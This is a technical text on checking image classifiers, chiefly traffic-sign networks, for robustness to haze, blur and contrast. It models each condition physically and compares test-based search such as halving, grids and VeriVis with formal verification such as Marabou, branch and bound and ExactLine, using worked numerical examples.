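Streaks of this length occur on roads. Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset and Model for Realistic License Plate Deblurring*, photographed traffic from 10 to 20 m away on roads with a 70 km/h limit. They used two cameras side by side, one set to a very short exposure and the other to a longer one. The blur in the longer exposures was 20 to 50 pixels.

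When the camera turns during an exposure, the length of the streak in pixels is the angle it turns through, divided by its angle of view and multiplied by the width of the picture in pixels. *A Shape-Aware Total Body Photography System for In-focus Surface Coverage Optimization* (2025) describes a camera that circles a patient at 9 degrees per second. During an exposure of 1/500 second, it turns 0.018 degrees, which makes a streak of 2.32 pixels.

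To compare a streak with Gaussian blur, we can match their standard deviations. An even streak of length b has a standard deviation of b/√12, so a 26-pixel streak corresponds to a σ of about 7.5. If the engineer shrinks a sign from 160 pixels across to 32 for the classifier, the blur shrinks by the same factor of five, to a σ of 1.5, which is a blur level of about 0.72 in DeepCert's released code. The match is only partial, because a streak runs in one direction while Gaussian blur spreads in all directions. The speed also has to be the speed across the picture, since a car driving straight at a sign blurs it far less than one driving past it.

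Poor focus turns each point of light into a disc. For a simple lens, the diameter of the disc on the sensor is

c = A · |s − s₀|/s · f/(s₀ − f)

where A is the width of the lens opening, s the distance to the object and s₀ the distance at which the lens is focused. If an 8 mm lens with a 4 mm opening has slipped to a focus of 1 m, a sign 50 m away produces discs 0.032 mm wide, or about eight pixels. The standard deviation of an even disc along any direction is a quarter of its diameter, so this is a σ of about 2 before any shrinking.

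Contrast has no comparable law, but a printed chart of grey patches is enough to measure it. If the camera on site records every patch below 0.2 as black and every patch above 0.8 as white, ε is 0.4.

### What the simple formulas leave out

DeepCert's haze is equally strong everywhere in a picture, while real fog hides distant things more. In real fog with a visibility of 163 m, a car at 10 m has a haze level of 0.17, a sign at 50 m has 0.6, and a building at 200 m has 0.97. This difference matters a great deal for a photograph of a whole street, but hardly at all for a picture cropped closely around a sign, because all of the sign is at the same distance.

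Adding realistic fog to such a photograph requires knowing the distance to everything in it. Sakaridis and colleagues started from distances estimated with a pair of cameras, and had to repair large holes and errors in them. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, estimate the distances from a single photograph with a neural network, because methods that rely on a laser scanner often leave everything beyond its range free of fog. They also describe earlier methods that make the fog patchy with random patterns, or give red, green and blue different attenuation coefficients. *SynFog* uses one coefficient for all visible light, on the grounds that fog scatters all colours alike, so separate coefficients are probably the least important refinement for fog.

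The model's assumption of a single airlight colour generally holds only by day, because at night headlamps and street lamps light the fog unevenly. Glare is a different problem, since it adds light to only some parts of the picture. Durand and colleagues class lens flare and snow as more complex than the viewpoint changes they verify.

Paterson and colleagues' blur formula represents water on the lens poorly because it blurs the whole image evenly. They name droplets and grease as causes of blur, but leave raindrops that affect only part of the image to future work. A makeshift solution is to blur only a round patch, which adds the patch's position and size to the parameters.

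Conditions also occur together. In poor light, a camera can lengthen the exposure, which increases motion blur; amplify the signal, which increases noise; or open the lens wider, which narrows the range of distances in focus. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a camera simulator, models all three effects. A classifier used at dusk is therefore likely to receive pictures that are both blurred and noisy. None of DeepCert's three formulas adds noise, and testing each condition separately can miss failures that occur only in combination.

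An engineer who combines formulas should apply them in the order of the light's path, with haze first, then blur, then noise and contrast. The order makes no difference for uniform haze and blur, but it does for haze and contrast. At ε = 0.4 for both, haze followed by contrast turns a pixel value of 0.3 into 0.63, and contrast followed by haze turns it into 0.50.

### When a better model is worth its cost

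The simple formula is good enough if a moderate error in it would not change the decision. Suppose the system must read signs 50 m away in visibility down to 300 m, which is a haze level of 0.39. A classifier that fails on most pictures at 0.1 is not ready, and one that fails only above 0.9 has a wide margin, even if the formula is somewhat inaccurate. Distance maps, gamma correction and photographs of real fog are worth the effort when the classifier starts failing between about 0.3 and 0.5, or when it looks at whole scenes, for which uniform haze is the wrong model.

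Adding more physics can quickly increase the computation needed. Mohamed and Huang mention a fog model that follows how light scatters in each direction, but it needs a lot of memory and computing time, so they chose the simple law with better distances instead. In 440 side-by-side comparisons, people preferred their pictures to those of an established method 93 per cent of the time. This is evidence about what looks real to people, but it does not show that a classifier fails at the same level in artificial fog as in real fog. An engineer could check that with even a few dozen photographs taken at a known visibility. There is reason to check artificial blur against real blur too, because Gong and colleagues report that networks trained to sharpen artificially blurred pictures do poorly on pictures with real blur.

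Sometimes the accurate model is easy to obtain. A traffic sign is flat, so when the camera moves or turns, Durand and colleagues can calculate exactly where each point of the sign will appear without modelling the rest of the scene. A sensor's manufacturer may also supply a formula. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of an industrial wildfire detector, had such a formula for blur, but trained a neural network to imitate it because a verifier could not handle the original.

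### Ready-made sets of corrupted pictures

Engineers can borrow formulas from public benchmarks instead of writing their own. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five levels of severity, to the test pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It has 15 main effects and four extra ones.

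Researchers still use it in 2026, but with some care at the highest level. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering the internal representations of image networks, leaves out level 5 because the object is often unrecognisable.

ImageNet-C has several successors. ImageNet-C-bar, which Muthukumar and colleagues mention, adds ten more effects. *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (2024) describes two other successors, ImageNet-3DCC and CCC. ImageNet-3DCC has 12 effects that account for the scene's three-dimensional shape, also at five levels of strength. CCC changes gradually from one condition to another, as weather does.

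These sets are useful for a first comparison of classifiers, but five levels are too coarse for finding a failure threshold. If a classifier is right at level 2 and wrong at level 3, the threshold is somewhere in between, and the levels are not tied to a visibility in metres or an exposure time. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticises such benchmarks for grouping effects by convenience rather than physical cause. It also notes that the more physically based camera studies lack a common scale of severity, and proposes a way to connect the benchmarks with these studies. Until engineers have such a scale, the practical course is to take the benchmark's formula, vary its strength continuously, and calibrate it for the camera in question.

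### How the form of the formula affects verification

Testing works with any formula that a computer can evaluate, but a verifier has to cover all strengths at once, so the form of the formula matters. Haze is the easiest case. Once the picture and the haze colour are fixed, x and C are constants, and each pixel value is x + ε(C − x), which is linear in ε. A verifier for ReLU networks already handles linear relations, so it can include all 3,072 of these equations with ε as the only unknown. Haze with gamma correction loses this advantage, and so does haze that depends on distance, because exp(−βd) follows a different curve at each distance.

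Contrast is not linear in ε. A pixel of 0.3 goes to 0.25 at ε = 0.2, to 0.17 at 0.4 and to 0 at 0.6, so equal increases in ε cause larger and larger changes. Substituting g = 1/(1 − ε) turns the formula into clip(0.5 + g(x − 0.5)), which is linear in g apart from the clipping, and two ReLUs can do the clipping. No single substitution makes all the weights of a Gaussian blur linear, because they change with σ along different exponential curves. Verifying blur therefore takes either approximations or simpler kernels whose weights are linear in a strength z. The released DeepCert code can pass only haze and L∞ changes to a verifier.

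Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and Pei and colleagues use this to get around the problem. Many nearby levels give exactly the same picture after rounding, so there are only finitely many different pictures, and a computer can sometimes try them all. Pei and colleagues calculate that a 299 by 299 pixel picture has at most 95,496 distinct versions when rotated by up to 2 degrees either way.

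White haze gives even fewer versions of a picture. A colour value v can only rise from v to 255, in at most 255 − v steps. The 256 possible starting values allow 32,640 steps in total, so one picture has at most 32,641 hazy versions, whatever its size. Running the classifier on all of them would settle the question for that picture without a verifier. This works only if the classifier receives rounded values, and DeepCert's haze function does not round them.

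## Finding counterexamples by testing

The quickest way to look for a haze counterexample is to run the classifier on the same picture at different haze levels. Each run usually takes milliseconds but tests only one level. The choice of levels matters because the classifier can fail at a level between two that it passes.

### Halving the interval

DeepCert looks for a picture's failure threshold by repeatedly halving an interval of levels:

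1. Run the classifier on the clear picture. If the answer is wrong, record a threshold of 0 and stop.
2. Otherwise, start with the interval from 0 to 1. The classifier is right at the lower end and presumably wrong at the upper end.
3. Run the classifier on the picture at the midpoint. If the answer is right, the midpoint becomes the new lower end. If it is wrong, the midpoint becomes the new upper end.
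4. Repeat step 3 until the interval is narrower than a chosen width.
5. Output the picture at the upper end as the counterexample.

Paterson and colleagues chose an interval width of 0.002. Nine halvings shrink the interval to 1/512, or about 0.00195, so each picture takes ten runs, including the clear one. Their speed-limit test set has 4,110 pictures, so testing one network under one condition takes about 41,000 runs, or a little fewer because a picture that the network misclassifies when clear needs only one run.

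The presumption in step 2 can be false. At full strength, every picture is a plain rectangle of the haze colour, which the network must still assign to a class. Both of the most accurate sign networks classify it as a 50 km/h sign, so a real 50 km/h sign can be classified correctly all the way up to level 1. The halving then ends just below 1, and the picture at the upper end is not a failure. An engineer should therefore run the classifier on the final picture before calling it a counterexample.

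### A failure that halving misses

If the classifier is wrong at level 1, halving always ends at a level where the answer changes from right to wrong. That level is the true failure threshold only if the answer, once wrong, stays wrong as the haze thickens.

A picture of one grey pixel is enough to show the problem. The pixel has value 0.2, and white haze at level ε raises it to 0.2 + 0.8ε. Suppose the classifier's margin is

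m(ε) = 0.05 − ε + 2·max(0, ε − 0.1) − 2·max(0, ε − 0.3)

which a network with two ReLUs can compute. The margin starts at 0.05, falls to −0.05 at ε = 0.1, climbs to 0.15 at ε = 0.3, and then falls for good. The classifier therefore fails between 0.05 and 0.15 and again from 0.45 upwards. The clear picture passes, and the nine halvings go like this:

| Level tested | Margin | Answer | Interval that remains |
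|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.05 | Wrong | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | Right | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.075 | Right | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | 0.0125 | Right | 0.4375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4688 | −0.0188 | Wrong | 0.4375 to 0.4688 |
| 0.4531 | −0.0031 | Wrong | 0.4375 to 0.4531 |
| 0.4453 | 0.0047 | Right | 0.4453 to 0.4531 |
| 0.4492 | 0.0008 | Right | 0.4492 to 0.4531 |
| 0.4512 | −0.0012 | Wrong | 0.4492 to 0.4512 |

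Because the classifier answers correctly at 0.25, the procedure never tests a lower level. It reports a threshold of about 0.451, nine times the true one. If the pixel were part of a sign 50 m away, the classifier would fail when visibility is between about 2.9 km and 920 m, which is far more common than dense fog. The engineer would wrongly conclude that it works until visibility drops to about 250 m.

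The table also shows that the margin does not fall steadily with haze: it is 0.05 on the clear picture and 0.10 at level 0.25. A tester who records margins as well as right and wrong answers can pick out such pictures for a closer look without running more tests.

How often this happens depends on the condition. For haze it seems uncommon, at least on small networks. Using formal checks, Paterson and colleagues found one such picture from CIFAR-10 and none among 30 traffic signs. Pei and colleagues plotted every failing level for MobileNet, a network for classifying everyday photographs. When they smoothed a picture by averaging over a square box, the network failed at every box size above 6 pixels, which is the pattern that halving relies on. When they changed the brightness, the failing levels followed no obvious pattern.

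Steering networks behave similarly. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 42 camera effects at five strengths to recorded road pictures and measured the error in the steering command. The error rose steadily with strength for 32 effects. For the other ten, it stayed nearly flat, rose unevenly, peaked at a middle strength or, in one case, fell. So halving is a reasonable default for haze and blur but a poor choice for brightness.

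### Finer grids and guided search

The simplest remedy is to test evenly spaced levels. In the one-pixel example, a grid with a step of 0.2 misses the early failure, because the margin is 0.05 at both 0.2 and 0.4, and the first wrong answer it finds is at 0.6. A step of 0.1 finds the early failure, because the margin at 0.1 is −0.05. A grid always hits any band of failures at least as wide as its step, but it can miss a narrower one.

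| Method | Runs per picture | Runs for 4,110 signs | Lowest failure found in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving to a width of 0.002 | 10 | 41,100 | 0.451 |
| Grid, step 0.2 | 6 | 24,660 | 0.6 |
| Grid, step 0.1 | 11 | 45,210 | 0.1 |
| Grid, step 0.1, then halving in the first gap where the answer turns wrong | 17 | 69,870 | 0.05 |
| Grid, step 0.002 | 501 | 2,059,110 | 0.05 |

The coarse grid followed by halving is the best trade-off here, because it finds the true threshold with seven more runs per picture than halving alone. Even the finest grid is often practical, though. Pei and colleagues measured 5.9 milliseconds per picture for VGG-19, a large classification network, processing pictures in batches on a laptop. At that speed, 41,100 runs take about four minutes and two million take less than three and a half hours.

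Gradient search uses the slope of the margin to decide whether to try more haze or less. In the example, a search that starts at 0 and moves in steps of 0.02 towards lower margins reaches a failure at 0.06 on its third step. A search that starts at 0.35 moves up to 0.45 and misses the early failure, so the engineer has to start from several levels. Computing the slope exactly requires access to the network's weights and roughly twice the computation of an ordinary run. With only one parameter, two runs at neighbouring levels give nearly the same information.

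Pei and colleagues compared gradient search with testing every brightness level, and the exhaustive test found up to 64.8 times as many failures. That figure exaggerates the practical difference, because it counts every brightness level at which the classifier fails on a picture, and an engineer may need only one.

Grid search requires too many tests when there are several parameters. Ten levels each for haze, blur, contrast and noise make 10,000 combinations per picture. With random search, the number of tries needed depends only on the share of combinations that fail. If 1 per cent fail, 299 random tries have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 10,000 fails, it takes about 30,000 tries to have the same chance.

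Bayesian search aims to use fewer runs by fitting a statistical model to the margins measured so far. It next tests a combination where the model predicts a low margin or its prediction is very uncertain. Fitting the model also takes time, so the method suits driving simulators, where one run lasts seconds or minutes, better than classifiers that run in milliseconds.

### Testing every distinct picture

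For some conditions, rounding leaves so few distinct pictures that a tester can run them all. Pei and colleagues built VeriVis to do this. It finds the parameter values at which the rounded picture changes and runs the system once for each. In their experiments, the system's top answer had to stay the same as on the unaltered picture. The table gives the largest possible number of versions of a 224-by-224-pixel picture and the average time VGG-19 needed per picture.

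| Change | Range | Distinct versions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average smoothing | Boxes 2 to 10 pixels wide | 9 | 1.4 s |
| Brightness | Up to 100 steps darker or lighter | 200 | 5 s |
| Shift | Up to 10 pixels | 400 | 8.6 s |
| Contrast | Values multiplied by 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225 s |
| Rotation | Up to 2 degrees either way | 95,496 | 715 s |
| Shear | Up to 0.01 either way | 250,000 | 1,864 s |

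The number of possible versions of a picture does not depend on its size for brightness and contrast changes, but grows quickly with size for rotation and shear. The paper's detailed counts give 225,552 rotated versions at 299 by 299 pixels, although its introduction gives a smaller number for that size.

VeriVis only runs tests, but when every version passes, the result is a proof for that picture, kind of change and range. The proof requires that the list of versions is complete, that the classifier receives the rounded picture, and that it always gives the same answer to the same input. Brightness, contrast, shifts and rotation of stored image files can meet these conditions, as can rounded white haze. This haze produces at most 32,641 versions per picture. VGG-19 would take a little over three minutes to classify them for one picture and about nine days for 4,110 pictures.

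For blur, testing nine box sizes gives a proof that covers only average smoothing with whole-number boxes from 2 to 10 pixels, whereas the blur of a real lens varies continuously. Gaussian blur also produces finitely many different pictures, because pixel values are rounded. To test them all, however, a tester would have to find every blur level at which any pixel value changes, and these levels differ from pixel to pixel.

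Median smoothing blurs a picture by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In a test on 100,000 pictures, MobileNet's answer stayed the same at all four sizes of smoothing for only 28.5 per cent. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 70.7 per cent.

VeriVis needs no access to a system's internals, so Pei and colleagues also ran it on five commercial image-recognition services, including those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They tested only the kinds of image change that have few possible versions, because each query cost a tenth of a cent and took Google's service 0.9 seconds. Checking every small rotation of one picture would have taken a full day and cost about $95.

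Combining conditions multiplies the number of versions to test. Smoothing, brightness and shift together give 9 × 200 × 400 = 720,000 versions of each picture, which would take 71 minutes to test at VGG-19's speed. In tests on ten pictures, combined changes caused more failures than the product of the counts for the separate changes.

### Expecting the same answer in any weather

A tester needs to know the right answer for each altered picture. This is easy for labelled pictures of signs, because the altered picture keeps the original's label. A frame from a car's camera has no class label, and more than one steering angle may be acceptable.

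*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) solved this by comparing the system's outputs on original and altered versions of the same photograph. A car should steer in much the same way whether the road is clear or foggy. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. DeepTest applied nine changes, including blur, fog and rain, to road photographs and looked for large changes in the steering angle. It found thousands of errors in three networks from Udacity's public self-driving competition. *DeepRoad* (2018) applied the same rule to two weather conditions and also found thousands of inconsistencies, but it used a neural network to add the weather to its pictures. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also uses generated scenes, which it makes with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

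The rule is still common because it needs no labels. *SETA* (2026) applies it to a railway vision system, using the system's answer on the unaltered picture as the reference for versions with snow, frost, fog or blur. But that reference may be wrong. If a classifier gives a sign the same wrong label with and without fog, the test passes, and if it labels the sign correctly only in fog, the test fails. DeepCert's model 1A misclassifies 18 per cent of clear signs, so using the true labels is much better for that model.

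DeepTest also prioritised, among its many possible test pictures, those that activated neurons earlier tests had left inactive. This approach assumes that pictures activating the same neurons lead to similar behaviour. Combining several changes doubled the share of activated neurons on average. More recent experiments suggest that this share is a poor guide to failures.

### Test generators from 2025 and 2026

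Much of the newer work deals with conditions that occur together. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026), for instance, applies several geometric changes to each underwater picture at once to make the test more realistic. The number of combinations makes this difficult, and two tools from the same group address the problem in different ways.

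*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) gives each of three conditions six levels, from 0 (absent) to 5, which makes 216 combinations. It measures accuracy for the 91 combinations with at most two conditions present, then trains a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict accuracy for the other 125.

If the conditions acted independently, a network's accuracy under two of them together would be the product of its accuracies under each. A network that gets 90 per cent of pictures right under one condition and 80 per cent under another would get 72 per cent right under both. The random forest is meant to learn the departures from this rule.

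Arif and colleagues tried the method on five tasks, including a network that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign in dark, blurred and badly transmitted pictures. Over groups of combinations, the predicted accuracy was generally within 7 percentage points of the measured one, and TestifAI needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer runs than a full test. The error reached 11 points for combinations with all three conditions at level 3 or higher, the ones TestifAI never measures. An engineer can use the predictions to decide where to look for counterexamples, but still has to run the classifier there to get a misclassified picture.

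TestNav searches for combinations that make the classifier perform worse without degrading the picture too much. These aims compete. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) describes the same conflict in robustness tests generally, where the change should be small but have a large effect on the system. The usual approach is to look for all the best compromises, which are the combinations that cannot be improved on one aim without doing worse on the other.

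In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) first tested all 1,296 combinations of noise, glass-like blur, brightness and pixelation on 10,000 small photographs. Using a standard measure of image similarity, they found that 27 combinations were best compromises. Of these, 18 mixed at least two conditions, so testing each condition separately would have missed them.

They then checked how early different searches found the 27. TestNav starts with 110 random combinations, mixes and alters the better ones, and repeats. On a scale where 1 is ideal, TestNav scored 0.70, a search that moved step by step to better neighbours scored 0.56, and random search scored 0.51. Most of the searches that followed neuron activity or the network's uncertainty did worse than TestNav at finding the best compromises, which is the evidence against guiding the search by neuron activity, as DeepTest does.

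However, TestNav reduces the number of tests only modestly. Across four tasks with pictures, text and program code, it had to measure between 36 and 89 per cent of all combinations before it found every best compromise. With only 1,296 combinations, an engineer may as well run them all. The search becomes more useful with more conditions or finer levels, since six conditions at six levels make 46,656 combinations.

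Other tools test whole driving systems. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) offers 38 fixed camera effects at five levels of strength. To set the top level, three people independently strengthened each effect until they could no longer tell from the picture how to drive. The top level is just below the point they agreed on. In a simulator, the tool starts at the lowest level and moves up until the car fails, so it finds the lowest of the five levels that causes a failure, even if the car would pass at a higher one.

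In tests on a real car, Lambertenghi and colleagues instead started at the strongest level and tried weaker ones only after a failure, to save driving time. One effect, which draws outlines over the picture, had caused larger steering errors on recorded pictures at weak levels than at strong ones. The car completed the route with this effect at the strongest level, so they never drove it at the weaker levels, where the risk may have been greater.

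PerturbationDrive can also search over the road, the effect and its strength together. By default, this takes up to 7,500 simulated drives of 30 seconds each, or about 62 hours if the simulator runs in real time. Leonhard and colleagues turned the kind of effect into a number by ranking the effects according to the harm they did in 2,450 simulated scenarios. This ranking may not hold for another system. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), the success rate in one simulator was 54 per cent in fog and 90 per cent with altered contrast, while in another it was 90 per cent in fog and 52 per cent with altered contrast.

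Tests on single pictures only roughly predict what a whole vehicle will do. When Lambertenghi and colleagues compared recorded pictures with real drives, steering error and failure rate were moderately correlated, at 0.56. But none of the five cases with the largest steering errors were among the five with the highest failure rates.

### When to choose testing

Testing suits large networks because the time per run grows with the size of the network but the number of runs does not, whereas a complete verifier's running time can grow exponentially. It also suits systems whose weights the engineer cannot see, and it is the only option for a commercial service that accepts only images.

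Testing is also the preferred method for conditions that a verifier cannot easily represent, such as image compression, drifting raindrops and fog that depends on distance.

Testing works well as a first pass over a whole dataset. The documentation of Contextual Robustness recommends it for an overall view of a network's robustness across many pictures, and suggests formal verification for a selected subset, which is ten pictures in its example. The best candidates for verification are pictures whose threshold is only just above the level that the system must withstand, and pictures whose margin dips and recovers as the condition gets stronger, because these are most likely to have a failure between the tested levels.

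## Proving the absence of failures under haze

Even a fine grid of tests leaves gaps between the levels tried. For haze, a formal verifier can cover the whole range at once because it treats the haze level as an unknown.

### The haze query

Paterson and colleagues used Marabou, a complete verifier for networks built from linear pieces, and extended it to accept haze. In the query for a 32-by-32 colour picture of a speed-limit sign, the unknowns are the 3,072 values of the hazy picture, the seven class scores and the haze level ε. A counterexample has to meet four conditions:

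1. The scores are those that the network computes from the hazy picture. This means one linear equation for each weighted sum in the network, and the rule "output = max(0, input)" for each ReLU.
2. The haze level ε lies between 0 and a chosen limit p.
3. Each value of the hazy picture equals (1 − ε) times the clear value plus ε times the haze colour. This gives 3,072 equations, all linear in ε.
4. At least one wrong class scores as high as the correct class, or higher.

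If the answer is SAT, Marabou returns a value for every unknown, including the haze level ε. The engineer adds haze to the picture at that level to produce the counterexample. If the answer is UNSAT, the network classifies the picture correctly at every level from 0 to p. The proof holds only for one picture and uniform haze of one colour, so each new picture needs a new query.

An engineer can also split the fourth condition into one query for each wrong class, which makes six queries for the signs. If all six are UNSAT, the picture is safe up to p. If some are SAT, the engineer learns which wrong classes can overtake the correct one.

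### Why halving works with proofs

A proof for p = 0.25 covers every level up to 0.25, including 0.1, whereas a correct answer in a test at level 0.25 does not show that the classifier is also correct at 0.1. If the classifier fails at 0.07, the query is SAT for every p from 0.07 upwards. As p grows, the answer can therefore change only once, from UNSAT to SAT, at the failure threshold.

The one-pixel classifier from the previous section, with margin 0.05 − ε + 2·max(0, ε − 0.1) − 2·max(0, ε − 0.3), fails for ε between 0.05 and 0.15 and again from 0.45. Halving with tests put its threshold at 0.451. Halving with queries gives SAT at 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, UNSAT at 0.031 and 0.047, SAT at 0.055 and 0.051, and UNSAT at 0.049. These nine queries place the threshold between 0.049 and 0.051, and the true value is 0.05.

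Queries take much longer than tests, so running fewer of them saves time. A SAT answer includes a failing level, which can become the new upper end of the interval. For example, if the query for p = 0.5 returns a failure at 0.07, the query for 0.25 is unnecessary. After an UNSAT answer for 0.25, the next query only has to cover levels above 0.25.

Testing first saves the most queries. If halving the interval with tests finds a failure at 0.451 and a correct answer at 0.449, one query for p = 0.449 determines whether there is an earlier failure. If there is none, this query replaces the nine that would otherwise be needed.

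A timeout doesn't show whether the search should try more or less haze next. The engineer then has to report a range, such as "proved safe up to 0.25, known to fail at 0.5". This may be enough if the system only has to handle haze up to 0.2.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

A verifier can split the problem into two cases, one where a given ReLU is on (its input is at least 0) and one where it is off. The query is UNSAT only if both cases are UNSAT. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, only linear conditions remain, and standard methods solve those quickly.

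The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so a practical verifier has to avoid most of the splits. It first computes the range of each ReLU's input over the allowed haze levels. For the one-pixel classifier with p = 0.04, both ε − 0.1 and ε − 0.3 stay negative, so both ReLUs are off and the proof needs no split. The margin is then 0.05 − ε, which is at least 0.01.

When a ReLU's input v can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the verifier bounds the ReLU's output between two straight lines. The upper line is u(v − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αv, where α can be any slope between 0 and 1. The verifier then uses these lines in place of the ReLUs to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin.

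Suppose we add 0.06 to the margin of the one-pixel classifier and ask about haze up to 0.4. The true minimum is now 0.01, at ε = 0.1, so the requirement holds. The first ReLU raises the margin, so we need its lower line, α(ε − 0.1). The second lowers the margin, so we need its upper line, 0.25ε. Together they give

m(ε) ≥ 0.11 − 0.2α + (2α − 1.5)ε

Within the range, the right-hand side falls as low as −0.49 with α = 0 and −0.09 with α = 1. The best choice, α = 0.75, gives a minimum of −0.04. This is still negative, so it does not prove the absence of failures, even though there is no counterexample.

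One split, on the first ReLU, completes the proof. If the first ReLU is off, ε is at most 0.1, the second ReLU is off too, and the margin is 0.11 − ε, which is at least 0.01. If the first ReLU is on, ε is at least 0.1, and the second ReLU's upper line becomes (ε − 0.1)/3, which again gives a margin of at least 0.01. The margin is positive in both cases, so the answer is UNSAT.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier splits a case when its bound is too loose, drops it once the bound is positive, and stops as soon as it finds a real counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the leading tools do this. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes α automatically and uses a graphics processor to compute the bounds faster. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers to record combinations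 of ReLU states found to be impossible and skip later cases that contain them. Marabou uses either a general solver for mixed linear and yes-or-no constraints or its own procedure, Reluplex.

Other verifiers pass a geometric shape through the network layer by layer, ensuring that it encloses every value the network could produce. According to *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021), these shapes become less precise with each layer, which is one reason deep networks are hard to verify. This imprecision also means that the shape from one proof often contains the shape from another problem at the same layer, in which case the verifier can stop early. In the paper's experiments with small patches and geometric changes, up to 95 per cent of new problems matched a stored shape.

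### Keeping the pixels tied to the haze level

The third condition of the haze query ties all 3,072 pixel values to the same ε. A simpler query would give each value only its own lower and upper limit, but it can produce false alarms.

Suppose two pixels have values 0.2 and 0.8, and a classifier's margin is the second value minus the first. White haze at level ε changes the values to 0.2 + 0.8ε and 0.8 + 0.2ε, so the margin is 0.6(1 − ε). For haze levels up to 0.9, the margin is smallest at ε = 0.9, where it is 0.06. Since the margin stays positive, the classifier doesn't fail on these pixels at any haze level in this range.

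With separate limits, the first pixel can range from 0.2 to 0.92 and the second from 0.8 to 0.98. The worst combination is 0.92 and 0.8, which gives a margin of −0.12. This counterexample is spurious because it has haze of level 0.9 at the first pixel and no haze at the second. An engineer can detect such cases by calculating the haze level ε from each pixel and checking whether the results agree.

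A proof with separate limits is still valid, because the larger set includes every hazy picture. However, it covers a smaller range of haze, here only p below 0.75. Splitting the range of ε into pieces extends the proof. The separate limits give a margin of at least 0.04 for ε from 0 to 0.7 and at least 0.02 from 0.7 to 0.9, so two queries prove that there are no failures up to 0.9, which a single query could not. A real network with thousands of pixels would probably need much shorter pieces.

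### The haze level as the only input

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) presents Semantify-NN, a framework that encodes the condition in a layer added before the classifier instead of in the query. For haze, this layer would take one number, ε, and output the 3,072 pixel values x + ε(C − x). The extended network has ε as its only input and must assign the right class for every value between 0 and p. The method can be used with any verifier that accepts a range for each input.

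Paterson and colleagues note that their own method differs in leaving the network unchanged. For uniform haze, the two methods use the same equations, so they must give the same answer.

The prepended layer can also merge with the classifier's first layer. If that layer computes Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the constants, then on the hazy picture it computes

(Wx + b) + ε·W(C − x)

Both W(C − x) and Wx + b are fixed for a given picture, so the merged layer has one input and far fewer weights. Merging matters for a verifier that tracks only a separate range for each value. Without merging, such a verifier would compute a range for each pixel after the prepended layer in the two-pixel example and again get a minimum of −0.12. The merged layer gives 0.6 − 0.6ε directly, with the correct minimum of 0.06.

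When the amount of haze is the only input, a verifier can also split the haze range instead of the ReLUs. Few ReLUs change state within a short range, so the bounds become tight. Splitting ranges would be infeasible with 3,072 independent pixels, since halving each range once produces 2^3,072 boxes.

The drawback is that every picture needs its own version of the layer. Until recently this was often hard to avoid, because version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard file format for such queries, could not express linear equations between unknowns. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, removes this limit, and that most tools in that year's competition could read it.

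### Solving the whole line exactly

Increasing uniform haze moves a picture along a straight line through pixel space, from the clear picture to a plain rectangle of the haze colour. Along that line, the margin of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and we can compute every piece.

In the original one-pixel example, the ReLUs switch on at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Running the classifier at ε = 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 gives margins of 0.05, −0.05, 0.15 and −0.55. Straight lines between these points give the margin everywhere else.

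| Haze level | Margin | Where the classifier fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 − ε | From 0.05 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | ε − 0.15 | Up to 0.15 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 0.45 − ε | From 0.45 |

Four runs of the network are enough to find every failing level.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a general method for this, called ExactLine. It first computes the inputs to the first layer of ReLUs at both ends of the line. If a ReLU's input is q at one end and r at the other, and these have opposite signs, the input crosses zero at a fraction q/(q − r) of the way from the first end to the second. These crossings cut the line into pieces. The first layer is linear within each piece, so the method can repeat the calculation for the next layer, and so on to the scores.

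The number of pieces stays manageable because the set is only a line. With l layers of d ReLUs each, the number grows at most in proportion to d^l. For three layers of 100 ReLUs, this is on the order of a million, compared with up to 2^300 on-off patterns. In practice, most ReLUs never change state along the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the method often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. It also handles convolution, max pooling and batch normalisation, which are common in image classifiers.

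One experiment applied the method to one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, varying the distance to an approaching plane. It found a band of "strong left" advice that evenly spaced samples had missed, in a stretch where the network otherwise advised a weak left turn. Another experiment computed the exact behaviour of three CIFAR-10 networks along the line from a black picture to each test picture. This is the haze formula with black as the haze colour, so the method can analyse haze across a whole test set of small pictures.

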